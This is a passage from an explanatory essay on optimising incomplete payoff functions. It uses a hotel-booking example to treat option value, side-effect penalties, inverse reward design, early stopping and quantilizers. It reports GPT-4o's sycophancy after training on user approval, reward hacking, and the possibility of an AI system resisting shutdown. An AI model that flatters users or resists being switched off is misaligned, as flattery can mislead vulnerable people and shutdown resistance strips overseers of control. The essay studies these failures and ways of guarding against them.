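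The update also involved an omission in the stricter sense. OpenAI said in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little thought to how their interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it, so it can't show whether they will regret acting on the advice a month later. The missing information probably matters little in most conversations, but it could be vital when the user is in a mental health crisis.

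OpenAI's checks had much the same gap as the reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, OpenAI's automatic evaluations did not catch the problem before release. Human testers were asked to concentrate on tone and style and were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, though some felt that the model was slightly "off". But some of OpenAI's users tried the new version and rated it well, which persuaded the company to go ahead. A test of whether people like an answer is likely to favour flattery for the same reason that a reward for their approval does.

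Training rewarded the model for pleasing people, and it learned to please them. Nothing in this account suggests that it tried to deceive its trainers. The account also doesn't establish how much each change contributed to the model's behaviour. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it removed the new reward together with all the other changes, including those to how the model used memory and more recent data. To measure the effect of the weakened component, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with only that component restored to its former strength.

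## What protects a component that nobody wrote down?

Designers can repair an omission by adding a term to the payoff function, but only once they notice it. How much they lose in the meantime depends largely on whether they can undo what the optimiser has done.

### What it is worth to wait

Suppose the traveller stays two nights and the program must choose between Hotel A, which is quiet, and Hotel D, which is not. Their stated payoffs are still 10 and 11 a night. The program assigns probability p to her being a light sleeper, in which case quiet is worth 3 units a night to her. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

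For a single night, A is worth 10 + 3p on average and D is worth 11, so D is better if p is below 1/3.

Now suppose that D lets its rooms only for the whole stay and gives no refunds, and that the program will learn after the first night whether the traveller is a light sleeper. Choosing D yields 22. Starting with A yields 10 + 3p on the first night. On the second night, the program can keep a light sleeper at A, for 13, and move anyone else to D, for 11, which averages 13p + 11(1 − p) = 11 + 2p. The total is 21 + 5p, so D is better only if p is below 1/5. If p is 1/4, the program should start with A, even though D would be better for one night.

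The threshold falls only because the choice of D is irreversible. If the traveller could leave D after one night, starting there would yield 11 + (11 + 2p) = 22 + 2p, and D would again be the better start whenever p is below 1/3. The threshold also returns to 1/3 if the program learns nothing after the first night, because the same choice is then best on both nights.

Economists developed this argument for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, are the usual starting point, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner decides whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible, and the planner learns the future benefits of each choice only at the start of the second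 period. The *option value* of preserving the land at first is the average second-period result when the planner makes the best choice after learning the benefits, minus the best average result from choosing beforehand. In the hotel example, this is 11 + 2p minus the larger of 11 and 10 + 3p.

| p | Second night, choosing after learning | Second night, choosing beforehand | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
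| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 11.67 | 11 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Option value is never negative, because someone who learns something can ignore it, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have overlooked it by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. At p = 1/4, such an analyst would value starting with A at 21.75 instead of 22.25, and so would commit the traveller to D, which is worth 22.

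Longer commitments make waiting more attractive. If the stay lasts N nights and the program learns after the first, D is better only if p is below 1/(2N + 1), which is about 5% for ten nights and 0.14% for a year. A designer can't estimate p for a component she has never thought of, but before a long and irreversible commitment, even a faint suspicion that her function lacks something is enough reason to wait.

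The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information as the three conditions for this kind of option value. Waiting can be irreversible too. If D will let its last room to someone else tonight, starting with A means staying at A for both nights, which yields 20 + 6p, and the threshold returns to 1/3. The size of the commitment can also be adjustable. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some conclusions of the original model need modifying when a planner can develop part of the land rather than all or none of it.

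### When no single decision matters much

AI alignment researchers call a situation *low-stakes* if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about how a system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. It must also be impossible for any AI system to corrupt its training or seize resources before people can respond.

In such a situation, developers don't have to foresee unusual cases. When new kinds of hotel appear, the program may choose badly for a while, but developers can train it on the choices it actually faces and it will adapt. Suppose a single decision can lower the payoff by at most r, and the system makes k decisions before training catches up. For some learning methods, the total shortfall over n decisions relative to a well-trained system is then at most a constant times r × k × √n. With r = 3 and k = 10,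 the average shortfall per booking is at most on the order of 0.3 after ten thousand bookings and 0.03 after a million. The proof requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, though advocates of the argument expect something similar to hold for them.

This guarantee assumes that the developers train the system on a payoff that counts everything. If they keep retraining the booking program on comfort and price, it will keep booking D. The developers still have to add the missing term themselves, but when the stakes are low, discovering late that it is missing does less harm. This protection can fail if no one understands what is happening, because thousands of harmless-looking decisions can add up to a change that nobody would have approved.

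### Leaving everything else alone

An optimiser can't reduce something it isn't allowed to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a simple version of this for their model of limited resources. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its initial level, and the stated payoff weighs the other attributes correctly at that level, then the stated and true payoffs are equal in every state the robot can reach.

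If the recommender must leave diversity and well-being at their initial 6 each, the true payoff rises from 16 to 19.5 and stays there. When the system is free to cut them, the true payoff is 14.1. The best possible is 20.

A good result depends on a good starting point. If diversity and well-being had started at 1 each, the same rule would have kept them there, and the true payoff could not have risen above 16. The rule also blocks worthwhile sacrifices. A traveller at Hotel B who must stay somewhere quiet can move to A but not to D. That restriction is right when D's stated payoff is 11, but when it is 14, moving to D would be worth the loss of quiet.

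The main difficulty is telling the robot what to hold still. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of things to protect is presumably large and unknown. Researchers have therefore tried penalising side effects in general. In a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, for example, the penalty depends on how far the likely states of the world differ from what they would be if the AI system had never existed.

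A general penalty can protect quiet without referring to it. Suppose the traveller is staying at B, and the program records many facts about each hotel but has no information about which ones matter. Moving to A would change one fact, and moving to D would change three, including the noise at night. The program subtracts a fixed penalty for each change.

| Penalty per change | B (no change) | A (one change) | D (three changes) | Program picks |
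|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 9.8 | 10.4 | D |
| 0.7 | 9 | 9.3 | 8.9 | A |
| 1.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 | B |

A small penalty leaves the problem in place, and a large one stops the traveller from moving at all. Any penalty between 0.5 and 1 gives the right answer, but only because the program records moving to D as a much bigger change than moving to A. If moving to D changed only two of the recorded facts, no penalty would make A score higher than every other option. And if the program had no record of noise, the penalty would protect quiet only by accident.

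### Revising the payoff along the way

People rarely give a system one objective and then leave it alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either sends the robot a new stated payoff or switches it off.

This doesn't help without further assumptions. In the worst case, the robot could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the human has time to react, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never destroys resources for nothing. It may still cut diversity, but only as far as it must to raise something in its payoff.

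The human can then make steady progress by including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those that currently add the most to the true payoff for the resources they use. As long as the robot changes the attributes only slightly, what it takes from the others is worth less than what it adds. When the sensitivities change, the human sends a new payoff. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react and must not prevent them from changing its payoff.

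This guarantees improvement but not the best result. To reach the best result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine revision with the previous idea. At each step the payoff includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. The table applies this to the recommender, running each step until the payoff can rise no further.

| Attributes in the payoff | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True payoff |
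|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Quality, well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue, quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every payoff in the table omits two of the four attributes, yet the platform reaches its best state.

The second step, however, requires the designers to put well-being into the payoff, and they had left it out because they could hardly measure it. Neth objects more generally that the method assumes people can measure every attribute at some point and know each one's sensitivity, which requires them to measure the true payoff. If they could do all that, it is unclear why they would need an incomplete payoff. The robot must also hold the other attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody can measure those either.

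Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm. Rough corrections can be enough. If the traveller complains after a night at D, the developers can add a term for quiet, and any value above 1 unit will make the program choose A, even though the right value is 3. But the complaint has to reach the developers, and they have to understand its cause. If she says only that she "slept badly", they might add a term for mattresses instead.

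Developers can also require a system to do well on several stated payoffs at once. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers use this technique, but that it fails when none of the payoffs measures the missing component. For example, ten travel websites that rate only comfort and price would all agree on Hotel D.

### Treating the payoff as evidence

Under the protections described so far, the optimiser still takes its payoff literally. *Inverse Reward Design*, the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that introduced the robot and the lava, instead has the robot treat its stated reward as evidence about the true reward. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. It then works out which true rewards would make that choice sensible, and plans cautiously to allow for all of them. Since the designer never considered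 lava, her reward gives no information about it, and a cautious robot goes round it.

The booking program can reason in the same way. Its developers had only quiet hotels in mind when they wrote the payoff, so the lack of a term for quiet is no evidence that quiet is worthless. Suppose the program allows that quiet may be worth either 0 or 3 units, and calculates the regret from choosing each hotel in both cases.

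| Hotel | Regret if quiet is worth 0 | Regret if quiet is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

One cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is A, whose regret is at most 1. A program that maximised the average payoff would instead choose D if it assigned a probability below 1/3 to quiet mattering. Uncertainty about the payoff therefore protects quiet only if the program is cautious or assigns that possibility a high enough probability.

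A cautious program must also detect the relevant feature and have some basis for deciding what to guard against. If it allows for the possibility that the traveller loves the sound of trains, so that quiet is worth −3, the largest regret at A rises to 4 and the same rule chooses D. If it guarded against every unfamiliar feature, including the colour of the curtains, it might reject every hotel its developers had not considered.

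Armstrong argues in the blog post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that ordinary maximisation can work well if the payoff reflects everything people know, including that they have left something out. In his example, the agent knows that humans care about 5 particular variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises that variable from zero to the square root of x.

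An agent that counts only the 5 known variables spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves all the others at zero. The average over the 105 variables that matter is then 0.67. Armstrong's agent maximises the expected average over all 105 without needing to find out which variables were missing. It gives each unknown variable a tenth of the weight of a known one, which raises the known variables to about 8.2 and the unknown ones to about 0.8, for an expected average of 1.17.

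This result depends on diminishing returns, which the square root provides. Another of Armstrong's posts, *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that is unsure which of two squares it should stand on. If every turn on the right square is worth the same, the robot should go to the more probable square and stay there. With even slightly diminishing returns, it should keep visiting both. For example, suppose the robot has ten turns, the chances are 60% and 40%, and the value of the right square is the square root of the number of turns spent there. The robot should then spend about seven turns on the more probable square and three on the other.

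The hotel example changes in the same way if the traveller stays longer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she is exhausted and needs quiet. If she does, her first quiet night is worth 10 units, the second 6, the third 3 and later ones less. The expected values of the first three are 2, 1.2 and 0.6, while D's advantage is 1 a night, so the program should book two nights at A and the rest at D. If quiet were worth a steady 3 units a night, it would book D throughout.

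An agent that maximises the average still neglects components that are hard to provide, which worries Armstrong because he thinks human value is fragile. When he makes some of the unknown variables much harder to raise, the agent leaves them barely above zero. He then defines the true payoff as the lowest of the 105 variables that matter, so neglecting even one ruins the result. If only a few variables are hard to raise, the agent leaves them low and accepts the risk that humans care about one of them. Once there are 40, the chance that humans care about at least one is about 99%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables together.

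Even if no variable is especially hard to raise, this protection lowers the five that humans are known to care about from 14 to about 1, because it raises all 1,005 equally. If the other 1,000 turned out to matter only slightly, this would be a great waste. Armstrong suggests a softer version of the minimum for less extreme cases.

The agent in this example also starts with a complete list of 1,005 variables, and knows that more of each is never worse. Armstrong acknowledges that such a list is hard to produce, and that the agent may not know whether people want a variable to be high or low. A reader doubted that any agent could do the calculations for as many variables as the real world has. In the other post, Armstrong says that the most important problem to solve in this area is probably the case where the true payoff is not among the candidates. Even if it is a candidate, a method that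 favours simple functions will give it too little probability, because the true payoff is usually more complicated than one with something missing. Someone who forgets quiet when writing a payoff may also forget it when listing what that payoff could have left out.

### Stopping early

The true payoff often rises before it falls as optimisation increases, so people can limit the damage by optimising less. Karwowski and colleagues work out when to stop if they know roughly how wrong the stated reward might be. They represent each policy as a point, based on how often it takes each action, and each reward as a direction. They then measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between them.

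An agent gains stated reward fastest when it moves in the stated reward's direction. Eventually it reaches a limit on what is possible and has to turn, so it gains less per unit of distance. Suppose the true reward's direction is at most 30° from the stated one. Once the agent moves at more than 60° to the stated direction, it could be moving at more than 90° to the true one, which would make the true reward fall. At 60° the agent gains stated reward at half the maximum rate, so it should stop when its rate falls below half. In general, if the two directions are at most θ apart, it should stop when the rate falls below sin θ times the maximum.

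Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simple simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated networks. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment, because the rule stops once any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. The faulty rewards were also mixtures of two random reward functions, rather than rewards with a component left out.

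When a designer omits a component, the angle between the stated reward and the true one depends on how much that component matters. Suppose the household robot can choose separately how often to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If every room is worth 1, leaving out the kitchen makes the angle about 35°. If the kitchen is worth 10, the angle is about 82°, and the robot should stop as soon as its rate of gain drops by 1%. A designer who forgot the kitchen would probably guess a small angle, and if the guess is too small, the stopping rule can fail as badly as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which works if those judgements include the kitchen.

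Neth discusses a less demanding version that he calls *chill optimization*. People run the optimiser until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop it, look for a better payoff function and try again. They don't need to know what they left out or how to measure it, only whether the true payoff is going up or down. The traveller would spend one night at D, find it worse than A and go back, losing 2 units. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step.

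Neth considers this plausible for public policy and for AI systems, but sees several obstacles. The harm may appear only after a delay, or something unrelated to the optimiser may have caused it. An institution may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Some choices are also irreversible. If D has already taken payment for a year, the traveller will notice her mistake the next morning but be unable to fix it.

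### Staying close to what people already do

A system can avoid many unforeseen harms by behaving much as people already behave. Laidlaw and colleagues' method for preventing reward hacking takes this approach, penalising a system for straying from the situations that arise under an ordinary base policy. If the base policy for the booking program is a travel agent who only ever uses A, B and C, a strong enough penalty rules out D, and the program books A. This works even if the travel agent has never told anyone why she avoids D.

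Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another way of using ordinary behaviour, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by the stated payoff and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each is in the base distribution.

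Suppose the base distribution makes Hotels A, B, C and D equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 picks at random from the top half by stated payoff, which is D and A, so its average true payoff is (11 + 13)/2 = 12. A maximiser picks D and gets 11. A random choice from all four would average 11.75, and the best choice, A, would give 13.

A limit on how much more likely any action can become protects the component. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 picks from a tenth of the base distribution, so it takes any given action at most ten times as often as the base distribution does. If the base distribution is human trades, and one in a million of those causes a crash, then at most one in a hundred thousand of the quantilizer's trades will. More generally, the average harm is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution, whether or not anyone has identified the harm. This assumes that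 the harm is never negative, so that good effects don't cancel bad ones in the average.

This limit doesn't help much with only four hotels, because D alone makes up a quarter of the distribution. It helps more in the earlier example with 10,000 hotels, where stated payoffs range from 0 to 10 and the 100 noisy hotels get a bonus of 1. The table gives approximate results if quiet is still worth 3.

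| How the program chooses | Chance of a noisy hotel | Average true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all hotels | 1% | 8.0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 2% | 12.5 |
| At random from the top 1% | 11% | 12.7 |
| The single highest stated payoff | over 99.9% | 10.9 |

The best hotel is worth about 13. Picking at random from the top 10% gives up only about half a unit of that and almost always avoids the noise. Picking from the top 1% does slightly better on average, because its quiet hotels are more comfortable or cheaper, but it lands on a noisy one far more often. Someone who thought quiet was vital would prefer the top 10%, so choosing q well requires some idea of how bad the unknown harm could be.

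When the stated payoff is complete, the quantilizer's randomness only lowers the expected payoff. The quantilizer will also pass over an excellent new option if the base distribution makes that option rare, and it inherits the faults of whatever it imitates. If half the bookings in the base distribution are at noisy hotels, the top half of the list could all be noisy hotels.

Repetition weakens the protection further. A program that picks from the top 10% has only a 2% chance of booking a noisy hotel each time, but about a 64% chance of booking at least one over fifty independent bookings. A noisy hotel means one bad night if guests can leave in the morning, but it may be more than they can tolerate if the booking commits them for years.
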